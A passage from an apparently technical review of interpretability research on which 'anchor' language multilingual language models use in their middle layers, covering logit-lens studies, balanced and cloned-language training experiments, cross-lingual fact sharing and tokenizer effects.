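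The researcher applied the logit lens at the first token of the reasoning. On the English science questions, Qwen-3's readings shifted to English at an earlier layer than those of the other two models. The readings for Qwen-3-Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar through most of the network and differed only in the last few layers, where Qwen-3-Swallow's shifted to English and CAT-Thinking's to other languages.

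These curves suggest that continued pretraining changed the middle layers more than the later training did, while the reward mainly affected the final choice of language. But this measurement doesn't distinguish Japanese from Chinese. Individual tokens in CAT-Thinking seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers on, whereas Qwen-3-Swallow, like Qwen-3, showed many Chinese ones. The last phase may therefore have replaced Chinese with Japanese, which the curves wouldn't show.

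Taking the readings at the first token is a more serious problem. CAT-Thinking had come to open its reasoning with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. This happened in 84.8% of cases overall and 99.6% of the science questions. The lens may therefore show how the model produces a stock Japanese phrase, which may differ from how it works on the problem. Qwen-3 and Qwen-3-Swallow were about to write English, so English in their later layers is not evidence of an anchor. Readings from later in the reasoning would be more informative.

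The study also shows that reasoning in Japanese is different from knowing about Japan. On a test of everyday moral judgements from Japan, Qwen-3 scored 70.8%, while Qwen-3-Swallow, which was trained on much more Japanese, scored 88.3%. CAT-Thinking, which was then trained to reason in Japanese, scored no higher, at 86.7%. The researcher suspects that the last training phase, which was mostly mathematics, programming and science, made the model lose some of its social knowledge.

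Clearer evidence that continued pretraining mattered comes from an experiment that skipped it. When Qwen-3 was trained on the same introductory examples and rewarded for Japanese, only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps, the same number as after 4,000. Those six came from problems that explicitly asked for Japanese. Qwen-3-Swallow, which had continued pretraining, reached 100% within a few hundred steps. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces occasionally, and continued pretraining evidently made Japanese reasoning common enough to reward. It may have done this by moving the middle layers towards Japanese, or by making the last layers better at turning the same states into Japanese words.

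## What anchors a multilingual model when no language dominates

In most of the models discussed so far, one or two languages made up far more of the training data than the rest. Some developers instead set out to cover twenty or more languages. Under the share view, such a model might have no anchor, a separate anchor for each group of related languages, or a latent language that matches the prompt's.

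### Extending the distance calculation

The earlier distance calculation placed two languages on a line. For many languages, give each language *i* a share *s<sub>i</sub>* and a point *v<sub>i</sub>*, and suppose all middle-layer states sit at one position *c*. The average squared distance to the next word is smallest at the weighted average of the points:

$$c = \sum_i s_i v_i$$

If the points are unit vectors at right angles to one another, so that no two languages are more alike than any other two, the squared distance from *c* to language *j* is

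$$|c - v_j|^2 = |c|^2 + 1 - 2s_j.$$

Only the last term differs between languages, so the language with the largest share is always the nearest, even if that share is well below half. In a model with 30% English and 22 other languages at about 3.2% each, English would still be the anchor, with a lead of 0.54 over the next language, compared with about 1.8 in Llama-2. The lead disappears only when the top shares are equal.

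A family of related languages could outweigh English even if each member has much less text. Suppose English has 25% of the text, four Romance languages have 10% each, and the rest is spread among unrelated languages. If the points for any two Romance languages have a dot product of 0.6, each one adds 0.6 times the combined share of the other three to its own. French then gets 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.28 in place of *s<sub>j</sub>*, slightly more than the 0.25 for English.

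The calculation also assumes that every prompt leads to the same position. A Korean prompt usually indicates that the next word will be Korean, so a model could keep a separate position for Korean, close to Korean words. Sharing one position saves capacity because whatever the model learns there serves every language. A model with spare capacity might benefit less from sharing. If it kept separate positions, its latent language would change with the language of the prompt, whatever the training mix.

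### How balanced Aya-23 is

The most studied models of this kind are Cohere's Aya-23 family, which covers 23 languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) describe the pretraining corpus as balanced but note that it is not public.

Cohere's own report doesn't support calling the model's pretraining data "balanced". *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) says the data included text from 23 languages but doesn't give each language's share. It uses the word instead for the sample of text used to train the tokenizer.

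The larger Aya-23 model, with 35 billion parameters, is a fine-tuned version of Command R, an earlier Cohere model. Cohere's documentation for a later release of Command R lists ten languages the company optimised it for, including English, Japanese and Arabic, and 13 more that were in the pretraining data. These are the same 23 languages, and the documentation again doesn't give their shares of the data. According to the OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, Command R's model card has no information on its training data. Cohere (2026) described the language mix of a newer model, Command A+, only as "Multilingual, covering 48 languages".

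So we don't know whether English is the largest language in Aya-23's pretraining text. It probably is, judging by multilingual mixtures whose makeup is known. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) documents one with 36.9% English, 33.4% text in 30 other languages, and mathematics and code for the rest. Russian, the second-largest language, makes up 18.1% of the total, about half of English's share, and Catalan makes up 0.06%.

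Researchers can sometimes estimate an undisclosed language mix from the model's tokenizer. Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring units, so the order of the merges reflects which languages were common in the text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that 39.0% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that French, the most common of them, made up only 2.9% of the text. The method would be misleading for Aya-23, because its tokenizer was built from a specially balanced sample and not from the mixture the model learned from.

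Fine-tuning can also affect the balance between languages. Aryabumi and colleagues trained Aya-23 to follow instructions in all 23 languages, using about 10.5 million examples. Such training could change which language the model's later layers favour, even if its pretraining text was mostly English.

### English and its neighbours in Aya-23

Trinley and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training text was about 8% multilingual tokens, and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 further pretrained in Chinese. They gave each model five translated word pairs and a sixth word to translate, in 54 tasks drawn from 13 languages. At every layer, they used the logit lens to estimate the probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms, then added these up for each of the 13 languages.

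They illustrate the differences with translation from English into Chinese:

| Model | Leading language in the middle layers | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | English | Few; Chinese only in the final layers |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Chinese | English, fading late; Japanese throughout |
| Aya-23-8B | English | Several in layers 20–27, including Japanese |

The researchers highlight the Japanese in Aya-23 because neither the question nor the answer was in Japanese. They suggest that the model draws on related languages rather than on English alone, which would fit the idea of local anchors. Zhong and colleagues similarly reported that, in their balanced models, a language close to the source or target often appeared in the intermediate layers.

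The evidence for a Japanese anchor is weak, though. Trinley and colleagues acknowledge that their Chinese and Japanese word lists probably still overlap somewhat. Japanese also showed up in Chinese-LLaMA-2, which isn't a balanced model, so a deliberately multilingual training mix doesn't seem necessary to produce it.

To compare the models across all 54 tasks, the researchers measured the area under each language's probability curve. They report that Aya-23 and Llama differed significantly in 8 of the 13 languages, but they name only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. English is not among the seven, so the comparison shows a stronger presence of several other languages in Aya-23 but not a weaker presence of English. The researchers note that English still had significantly higher probabilities in Aya-23 and call for care in interpreting the rest.

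The areas also cover every layer, including the last ones, where a model produces its answer. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Russian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean, so Aya-23 could score higher in those languages just by translating into them more confidently. The same problem affects another of the paper's results. In 12 of 13 cases, a language's probability depended on whether it was the output language, while in only 7 did it depend on whether it was the input language. Some effect of the output language is unavoidable when the measure includes the output.

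Trinley and colleagues found mostly Chinese in the middle layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2, but Zhong and colleagues found a mixture of Chinese and English in a larger version. According to Trinley and colleagues, the model's developers used LoRA and added 20,000 tokens to the vocabulary. So small additions to fixed weights, together with output rows for the new tokens, can apparently be enough to make the middle layers read mostly as Chinese, at least when the answer is Chinese.

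### What the neurons add

Trinley and colleagues also studied individual neurons, the units inside each layer that respond to some inputs more than others. They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words in French and Chinese sentences with translations into English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean. If balanced training made a model organise languages differently, its neurons might respond differently to these mixtures too.

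For each mixture, the researchers found the neurons that accounted for 90% of the activity and excluded any that all the languages used. They then measured how much the remaining sets overlapped. Mixtures based on French overlapped more than those based on Chinese in most layers of all three models: 28 of 32 in Aya-23, 31 in Chinese-LLaMA-2 and 24 in Llama. The average differences were tiny, between 0.004 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because even the Chinese-adapted model showed more overlap for French, the researchers attribute the difference to scripts and language families rather than the training mix.

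A second method, used only on Aya-23, picked out the neurons whose activity best separated mixed sentences from ordinary ones. Most were in layers 27–31, with a sharp peak in the last layer. By this method, the mixtures based on Chinese shared more neurons, an average of 332 against 138 for French, so the two methods give different results on which base language produces more sharing.

The researchers initially took the late peak as a sign that Aya-23 stays language-neutral until it has to choose an output language. They later concede that the neurons they found are better described as "code-mixing neurons", because the method selected for mixing rather than for a particular language. Neither analysis measures how close a state is to English words, so they provide little evidence about which language is the anchor.

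### English in whole sentences

Single-word translation is an unusual task for a language model. Schut and colleagues studied sentences that four models wrote themselves, and ranked the models by how many languages each covers. They gave each model the openings of 720 sentences, built around 72 everyday words such as "animal" and "money", and let it continue in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. For every word the model produced, they checked whether an English equivalent appeared anywhere in the logit-lens readings. GPT-4o judged the matches, and the researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand.

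When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" all appeared in English first. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the Dutch verb, so the model may have been planning ahead in English.

The table shows how often the researchers found an English match. The averages for Gemma and Aya are approximate figures that Trinley and colleagues quote from the study. The last column gives the average length of the Mandarin words in the researchers' list.

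| Model | Languages listed | Match, Mandarin | Match, average of four languages | Tokens per Mandarin word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | about 70% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 68% | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 55% | 1.80 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | about 50% | 1.47 |

The share view predicts this order, if covering more languages means a smaller share of English. The comparison between Aya and Gemma is the most convincing. They are similar in size and split Mandarin words into about the same number of tokens, so neither size nor a shortage of Chinese tokens explains the 30-point gap.

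Aya's advantage over Llama is less impressive. It is 14 points in Mandarin, which Llama doesn't officially support, but only about 5 on average. The three European languages must then come to roughly 53% in Aya and 55% in Llama, which is nearly the same. In addition, some of the European matches are words spelled the same as in English, such as Dutch "water".

The number of languages listed for a model is also a poor guide to its training mix. Schut and colleagues count Gemma-2 as trained on English alone, but *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that the text used to train an earlier Gemma tokenizer was 46% English and 28% other languages. Tokenizer text can differ from a model's training text, as it seems to have done for the first Llama. Still, the count of one language probably reflects the language support Google promised users rather than all the languages in Gemma-2's training data.

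The training mix also doesn't obviously explain why Mixtral showed more English than Llama even in French and German, which both models support. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may have less room for separate representations, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and showed the least English.

In Aya and Llama, English matches were rare for articles, prepositions and conjunctions, but not for nouns and verbs. One reason may be that a noun like "lake" has a near-exact counterpart in French, whereas the English counterpart of "du" depends on the sentence. Most of the lens studies use only nouns, so they probably overstate how much of a model's processing looks English.

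In their steering experiment, Schut and colleagues added one vector for a topic and another for the output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Topic vectors for the same word in different languages were very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, so the advantage of the English ones is more surprising. In another test, they blended the hidden states of an English question about a capital city with those of its translation. The answers generally stayed accurate, and all four models, including Aya, answered most often in English.

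This is good evidence that English still has a special role in Aya-23. But the lens count covered only English words, so it can't show whether Spanish or Japanese words appeared just as often. A score of 50% could come from a model with one anchor or several.

### When no language stands out

A neutral model would be hard to recognise with the logit lens. The table shows three made-up middle-layer states for the concept "flower" in a model with 13 languages.

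| State | English word | Each of the other 12 | All 13 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards English | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.975 |
| Unreadable | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

In the neutral state, almost all the probability is on words for "flower", split evenly among the languages. In the unreadable state, nearly all of it is on unrelated tokens, perhaps because the concept lies in directions that the unembedding doesn't use. A chart that plots each language's probability separately would show only low lines in both states.

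Trinley and colleagues ignored probabilities below 0.1 to avoid false matches. If thirteen languages were equally probable, each would have a probability of at most 0.077, so a perfectly neutral state would not have appeared in their charts. They report several languages in layers 20–27 of Aya-23, which has 32 layers, but a neutral space could exist below layer 20 without showing up in the charts.

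Adding up the translations, as in the last column, would distinguish the two cases. BLOOM's middle layers decoded mostly to symbols, so they look more like the unreadable row. But low totals wouldn't prove that a model lacks shared concepts. Testing for that requires a method that doesn't depend on words, such as copying hidden states between prompts.

Averaging over many prompts can also make a model look neutral when it isn't. If a model leans strongly towards French on French prompts and towards Korean on Korean ones, the average will show a little of each. Researchers looking for an anchor that changes with the prompt language therefore have to examine each prompt language separately.

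### Larger models and the language of the prompt

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, provide the main evidence for switching. They tested Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, each in three sizes, on multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages. They describe both families as trained primarily in English, so neither is balanced. Comparing sizes is still useful because, if a developer uses a similar language mix for every size, any change between sizes must come from something other than language shares.

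At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answer choices in the language of the question with that of their English translations:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{choices in the prompt's language})}{p(\text{choices in English})}$$

A value below zero means the state is closer to English. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the value fell below zero in the middle layers and rose again near the output, much as in Llama-2. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the state was closer to the prompt's language from layer 22 on. States in the larger Qwen 2.5 models also moved towards the prompt's language. Lim and colleagues conclude that models with more capacity process each language in a separate region, while smaller models have to process them in a shared space near English.

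The distance calculation would suggest this result if sharing a position is mainly a way to save capacity. But the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma showed the most English in the study by Schut and colleagues. Both results could be right, because Schut and colleagues counted any appearance of English, while Lim and colleagues measured which language had more probability.

The prompts may also have favoured the language of the question. The answer choices appeared in that language but never in English, so a model could raise the probability of the words it had seen by copying them. Larger models may simply be better at copying. A test with neither version in the prompt would be more convincing.

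Lim and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the answer words. They plotted the hidden states for 50 questions in several languages. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the hidden states for most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tighter clusters by language.

Separate regions seem to have a cost. The researchers ranked each question's answer choices by probability in two languages and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They call this consistency, and it equals 1 if the model ranks the choices identically in both languages. They also measured positive transfer, the share of the questions answered correctly in one language that the model also answers correctly in another:

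$$\mathrm{tr}^+(l_1, l_2) = \frac{|F_{l_1} \cap F_{l_2}|}{|F_{l_1}|},$$

where *F<sub>l</sub>* is the set of questions the model gets right in language *l*. If a model answers 60 questions correctly in English, and 45 of those correctly in Hindi, the transfer from English to Hindi is 0.75.

Larger models were more accurate but not much more consistent. For Qwen 2.5, the table shows how consistency varied with the lean towards the prompt's language. A negative number means that languages with a stronger lean had less consistent answers.

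| Test | Languages | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 122 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| mMMLU (exam questions) | 15 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| mHellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

On Belebele, which covers by far the most languages, the disadvantage was clear in the smallest model and disappeared in the largest. On mHellaSwag it stayed large at every model size, though that test covers only ten languages and uses automatic translations. Lim and colleagues think larger models can store and retrieve more knowledge in each language separately, and so depend less on sharing across languages.

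These correlations could arise because some languages are both poorly learned and far from English. Steering gives more direct evidence. The researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for English questions and their translations, then added it to the hidden states while the model read a question in another language. The smallest Gemma became more accurate and more consistent with English, and steering in the opposite direction reduced both. On the reading test, the gains were largest for Latin-script languages with low initial scores.

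The same push did much less for larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, it could make answers to the exam and everyday-situation questions more consistent with English while lowering accuracy, so the model may have been losing correct answers it had given only in the other language.

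## How the anchor responds when the language mix is varied on purpose

A clean test of the share view requires models that differ only in their language mix. *Double Trouble* points out that released models from different developers also differ in their text, compute, tokenizer, architecture and random seed (which sets a model's starting values). Guo and colleagues considered Llama-2 and Baichuan-2 about the closest match available among released models, but still called the comparison approximate.

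### The trouble with Jais

The table gives the training shares that Zhong and colleagues report for three balanced bilingual models. The last column gives the result of the earlier distance calculation for English and the specialised language alone, with English words at +1 and the other language's words at −1.

| Model | English | Specialised language | Rest | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
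| LLM-jp-3 13B | 45.8% | 48.6% Japanese | 7.4% | −0.03 |
| Lucie-7B | 33.3% | 32.1% French | 34.6% | +0.02 |
| Jais-family 6.7B | 59.0% | 29.4% Arabic | 11.6% | +0.33 |

The LLM-jp-3 row adds up to 101.8%, so at least one of its figures is wrong. If a single figure is 1.8 points too high, Japanese still leads English by 1.0 to 4.6 points.

In LLM-jp-3 and Lucie, the two languages' shares of the training data are so close that the calculation predicts almost no lead for either. Jais is a harder case because it was trained on twice as much English as Arabic. If the largest language in the corpus anchored the middle layers for every prompt, Arabic prompts should pass through English in Jais. But Zhong and colleagues group Jais with the balanced models, which they say relied mostly on their specialised language, and they name only Lucie as an exception.

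This counts against the simple rule, though not decisively. Arabic answers had low probabilities in these tests, possibly because of the machine translations. The translation experiments also left out Arabic, so we know only how Jais handles Arabic prompts, not which language it would favour for a French or Japanese one.

Perhaps a model can process a language without relying on English once its training text in that language passes a threshold, even if it was trained on more English. Arabic made up 29% of Jais's training text, whereas Japanese made up 0.1% of Llama-2's. Finding such a threshold would require a series of models with different language mixes.

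### Nine small models and one tokenizer

Harrasse and colleagues trained such a series on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Their main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each would have been trained on about 3.55 billion tokens of web text, so more English meant less text in the other four languages.

| English | Each other language | Tokens in each other language | Predicted English lead |
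|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 710 million | 0 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 444 million | 0.75 |
| 70% | 7.5% | 266 million | 1.25 |
| 90% | 2.5% | 89 million | 1.75 |

The last column comes from the distance calculation for many languages, which gives English a lead of

$$2\left(s - \frac{1-s}{4}\right) = 2.5s - 0.5,$$

where *s* is the English share. For comparison, the same calculation gave Llama-2 a lead of about 1.8.

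The researchers also trained four smaller models, with four layers each, on the same mixes of simple children's stories. A ninth model, with 12 layers, was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

All nine models use the same tokenizer, which the researchers built from equal numbers of tokens in the five languages. This avoids a problem with Baichuan-2, whose vocabulary changed along with its training text. The languages still aren't fully equal, since the tokenizer cut many Arabic words into meaningless pieces. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) found that a fairer tokenizer made a model's answers readable in earlier layers, especially in Arabic translation.

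Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to see what the models had learned. Each layer contains an MLP, which computes part of what the layer adds to the hidden state. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This lets researchers trace how an early feature affects the final word.

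The researchers trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language. This avoids a weakness of the grammar study by Brinkmann and colleagues, whose autoencoders were trained mostly on English. However, training stopped once the transcoders explained more than 70% of the variation in the MLPs' output, so the features may miss a fair amount of what the models do.

For each feature, the researchers counted the short passages in which it was active and worked out what fraction *p<sub>l</sub>* of them was in each language *l*. They then calculated a multilingual score, the entropy of these fractions, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

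$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_l p_l \log p_l$$

Here are two made-up features.

| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 92% | 2% | 2% | 0.24 |

Feature A is fully shared, and feature B is almost entirely French. A layer's score is an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often. If A were active on 1% of tokens and B on 4%, a layer with only these two features would score 0.39.

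In every 12-layer model, whatever its language mix, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same curve as the others, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B also showed this pattern. In the four-layer models, all layers had similar scores, so the pattern may require a certain depth.

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "an architectural property rather than a consequence of language dominance". The model without English supports this well, because it had no dominant language. But the result is not evidence against training data deciding the anchor.

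### A shared feature can still favour one language

The multilingual score depends on when a feature is active, while the anchor depends on what the feature adds to the hidden state. Suppose feature A represents "flower" in the earlier two-number example. It could add any of three vectors:

| Vector added by feature A | Leading word under the lens | Multilingual score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | "flower", 0.71 | 1 |
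| (1, +1.5) | "flower", 0.97 | 1 |
| (1, −1.5) | 花, 0.86 | 1 |

In all three cases the feature is equally active in all five languages, so its score is 1. A model built from such features would get the same score whether its anchor was English or Chinese. The model trained without English can hardly have an English anchor, yet its curve looks like those of the models trained with English. Similar curves at 20% and 90% English therefore show that both models share features across languages, but not which language those features lie closest to.

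Another measurement in the study comes nearer to the anchor question. Harrasse and colleagues listed each language's characteristic features, which had to be active on at least 3% of tokens and associated with that language. They then calculated how many of language *a*'s features were also on language *b*'s list:

$$\text{overlap}(a, b) = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a|}$$

| Average overlap | Model with 20% English | Model with 90% English |
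|---|---|---|
| Other languages with English | 77% | 84% |
| Other languages with one another | 89% | Nearly the same as with English |

The other languages' overlap with English rose with English's share of the training data, as the share view predicts. When all five languages had equal shares, the other four overlapped more with one another than with English. We'd expect the opposite if English had a strong tendency to be the anchor regardless of its share.

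But even at 90% of the training mix, English only matched the other languages. If English were the centre of the shared space, the other languages should overlap with it more than with one another. French and German overlapped more with English (83–84%) than with each other (78.1%), but Chinese and Arabic overlapped more with each other (86.6%) than either did with English.

These figures deserve caution. Under the paper's definition, a feature belongs to a language if at least half of the passages that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if its passages were split evenly between them, so the overlaps would be close to zero. The researchers must have used a looser rule to get figures around 80%, and the size of the overlap depends on what that rule was.

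The features also come from all layers. Features active this often are mostly specific to one language, and the study finds that those that determine the output language are in the last layers. A seven-point rise could therefore reflect changes near the output as much as changes in the middle layers.

Finally, there was only one model of each size for each mix, so we can't tell how much the overlap would vary between two runs on the same mix. *Double Trouble* shows how to deal with this. It trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and others on equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages. It measured how far English concepts moved along scales such as red to white, then subtracted the movement between English-only models with different random seeds.

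On average, the remaining movement was largest in the middle layers. Its direction depended on the language, so the same concept could move towards red with one language and towards white with another. The experiment didn't test which language's words were closest.

### What more English did to the other languages

Harrasse and colleagues also traced how their models completed prompts such as "the opposite of 'men' is". When a model answered correctly, it used a group of features related to both men and women. When it failed, it often copied "men".

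In the model trained on 90% English, this group of features was missing in the languages where the model failed. It appeared in Arabic when English was cut to 50%, and in more languages at 20%. Adding the missing features by hand corrected the Arabic answer. A language's share of the training text therefore seems to affect how reliably its prompts activate the shared features, which is a separate question from whether those features lean towards English.

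English activated the relevant features most strongly even in the model with equal shares. But the circuits did not always go through English. On some prompts, the researchers found no group of English features in the 90% model's late layers. This is weak evidence against the view that models translate everything into English and back, at least for models of this size.

The models are very small by current standards. In the 90% mix, Chinese made up 2.5% of the training data, about 19 times its share in Llama-2. But that came to only 89 million tokens, while Llama-2 was trained on 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. If the amount of text in a language, rather than its share, determines whether a model can process that language without relying on others, these models may depend on sharing between languages far more than large ones do. Lim and colleagues found that larger models kept languages further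 apart, which is consistent with this.

Harrasse and colleagues have released the models, so a direct test would take little work. Someone could apply the logit lens to Arabic and Chinese text in the four 12-layer models whose training data includes English, and check whether English's lead grows from nothing when English makes up 20% of that data to a large one at 90%.

### Copies of English with different token numbers

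Real languages differ in grammar, vocabulary, script and text quality, any of which might affect the anchor. Cloned languages remove these differences. Schäfer and colleagues found that two clones of English lined up much better in a 90/10 mix than in an even one. This too is evidence about sharing and not about the anchor, because cosine similarity is symmetrical. If the vectors for "dog" in the two clones are close together, the similarity doesn't show whether the rare clone moved towards the common one or both moved.

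Their experiments with ten clones suggest that dominance is only one of the things that encourage sharing. They measured token efficiency, which is the number of tokens a single-language model would need to predict a language as well as the mixed model does, divided by the number of tokens the mixed model read in that language. A value above 1 means the other clones helped.

| Mix | Tokens in each rarer clone | Token efficiency |
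|---|---|---|
| Two clones, 50% each | 600 million | 0.89 |
| Two clones, 90% and 10% | 120 million | 2.08 |
| Ten clones, 10% each | 120 million | About 1.7 |
| Ten clones, one with 50% | 67 million | About 3.6 |

The two clones in the first row are equally common. Two equal clones did not help each other but ten did, perhaps because a small model lacks the capacity to learn the same language ten times. Having a dominant clone helped with both two clones and ten.

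The order in which the model saw the languages also mattered. Schäfer and colleagues trained one model on text that was 90% the first clone until halfway, then 90% the second, so each supplied half the text overall. Compared with a constant even mix, perplexity on the second clone improved from 26.1 to 24.4, while perplexity on the first rose only slightly, to 26.5. Total share can't explain that difference. However, the same schedule worsened performance in both languages when the model was trained on English and French, so the result may reveal little about real languages.

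Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained models of up to about a billion parameters on two to eight clones in equal shares. With eight clones, a 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many steps to reach a certain accuracy as a model trained on ordinary English. Learning each clone separately should have taken eight times as many steps, because each clone supplied only an eighth of the text. This is a token efficiency of 8/5, or 1.6, close to the figure for ten equal clones in the earlier study. The model therefore shared some of its learning across clones, but much less than it could have.

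Howe and Wingate also showed that the models could share between clones. When matching tokens started with identical vectors, the disadvantage of having several clones disappeared. Ordinary training didn't lead to that solution. Adding translations between clones rarely helped, even though the models learned to translate almost perfectly. In small models, it helped only with six or eight clones and a large proportion of translated text.

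Another version of the experiment used real languages and trained small models on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia. Models with one ordinary tokenizer for both languages did little better than models that used completely separate tokens for each. The larger models in this test were trained on too little text to show whether the same holds at scale.

### Sharing structure without sharing facts

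Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, looked at whether facts cross from one language to another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added each to the training text up to 1,000 times in either or both of two languages. They then tested the model and compared how much each exposure helped:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{gain per exposure in the other language}}{\text{gain per exposure in the test language}}$$

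A value of 100 means that training on a fact in the other language helps the model as much as training on it in the test language. At a value of 1, it takes 100 training examples in the other language to match the gain from one in the test language. All the mixes in the table were 50/50.

| Languages | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 |
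| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 |
| Two English clones | 360 million | −2.6 |
| Two English clones | 7 billion | −1.5 |
| Clones, 20% of each token vector shared | 360 million | 8.6 |
| Clones, 50% of each token vector shared | 360 million | 82.7 |
| Clones, identical vectors at the start only | 360 million | 78.6 |

Negative scores are noise around zero. The model shared no facts between two copies of the same language, even when it was as large as the smallest Llama-2. The token vectors of the two copies formed similar patterns, but matching tokens were in different places. Gaber and colleagues conclude that the model learned the same structure twice and did not connect the two versions.

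The last row shows that starting with matching vectors helped a great deal, though the vectors moved somewhat apart during training. The success was less complete than Howe and Wingate's, but Howe and Wingate measured how well the model predicted text, while Gaber and colleagues tested factual knowledge.

This result and the shared features that Harrasse and colleagues found in every mix can both hold in the same model. A feature for plurals or for the end of a list can be active in every language while the model stores the fact about the bicycle company in only one. Gaber and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that common structure can emerge without shared tokens but that shared knowledge doesn't come with it. The experiments also differ. Harrasse and colleagues used five languages, which may encourage more sharing than two, and their ordinary tokenizer gives those languages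 some tokens in common, such as numerals and many Latin-script word pieces, whereas clones have none.

This may explain the Jais result. A model with enough text to learn two languages largely separately is less likely to route one through the other, so its latent language will tend to follow the prompt. An English majority of two to one might not be enough to change that. Llama-2 had so little Chinese and Japanese text that it could probably learn those languages well only by borrowing from English. On this account, dominance affects the anchor partly by determining whether the smaller language depends on the larger one. This is speculative, because Schäfer and colleagues found that English and French were no more closely aligned in uneven mixes than in even ones, and the other two clone studies used only even mixes.

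Clones would also allow an unusually clean test of the anchor itself, because the two versions of a word have the same meaning and the same number of tokens, and the only advantage either has is its share of the training data. In a 90/10 model, researchers could feed in text from the rare clone and use the logit lens to see whether the common clone's version of the next word appears first. If frequency decides the anchor, training a second model with the shares reversed should reverse the result. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence against the frequency view.

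### Changing the share without changing the amount

In the sweep by Harrasse and colleagues, raising English's share also left less text in the other languages. Foroutan and colleagues separated these two changes in models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on 30 languages.

| Design | Text in other languages | Total text | Prediction of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total | Shrinks as English grows | 100 billion tokens | Stable up to about 40% English, then worse |
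| Fixed multilingual text | 90 billion tokens | Up to 225 billion tokens | Little change up to 60% English |

Performance in the other languages fell in the first design because they had less text, and adding English without removing their text did little harm. Comparing the two designs would also be useful for studying the anchor. If it depends on relative share, the English lead should grow in both designs. If the other languages only need a sufficient amount of text, the lead should grow much less in the second. Foroutan and colleagues measured prediction and test scores, so their results don't show which of these happened inside the models.

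The experiments also varied the order in which the languages were introduced. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on English for the first quarter of the run and then on all the languages together. By the end, it predicted the other languages about as well as a model trained on all of them from the start.

These two models could help explain why English persisted in Swallow, where it came first in training and made up most of the text. Bayazit and colleagues have tracked latent-language estimates during pretraining, but a single run can't separate the effect of language order from the effect of how much text each language supplied. The English-first model doesn't fully separate them either, because it was also trained on more English in total.

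## How tokenizers affect which language appears dominant

Baichuan-2 and Swallow differ from Llama-2 in both vocabulary and training text. If the anchor language of such a model differs from Llama-2's, the cause could be the tokenizer, the text or both.

A tokenizer can distort the measurement, because the logit lens only scores tokens in the vocabulary. Some of the English that appears in the middle layers would then be an artifact. The tokenizer can also change what the model learns, because a word with its own token may be easier to learn than one split into several. In that case the English would be real, but English's share of the training data would not be the direct cause.

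### Words and characters the lens can't identify

Cui and Yao (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, counted only about 700 Chinese tokens among Llama-2's 32,000. When a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer writes it as bytes in UTF-8, which uses three bytes for most Chinese characters. For example, 准 becomes 0xE5, 0x87 and 0x86. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-2 to translate "préparation" into Chinese. The correct answer, 准备, begins with 准, so the lens could show only 0xE5 for the start of it.

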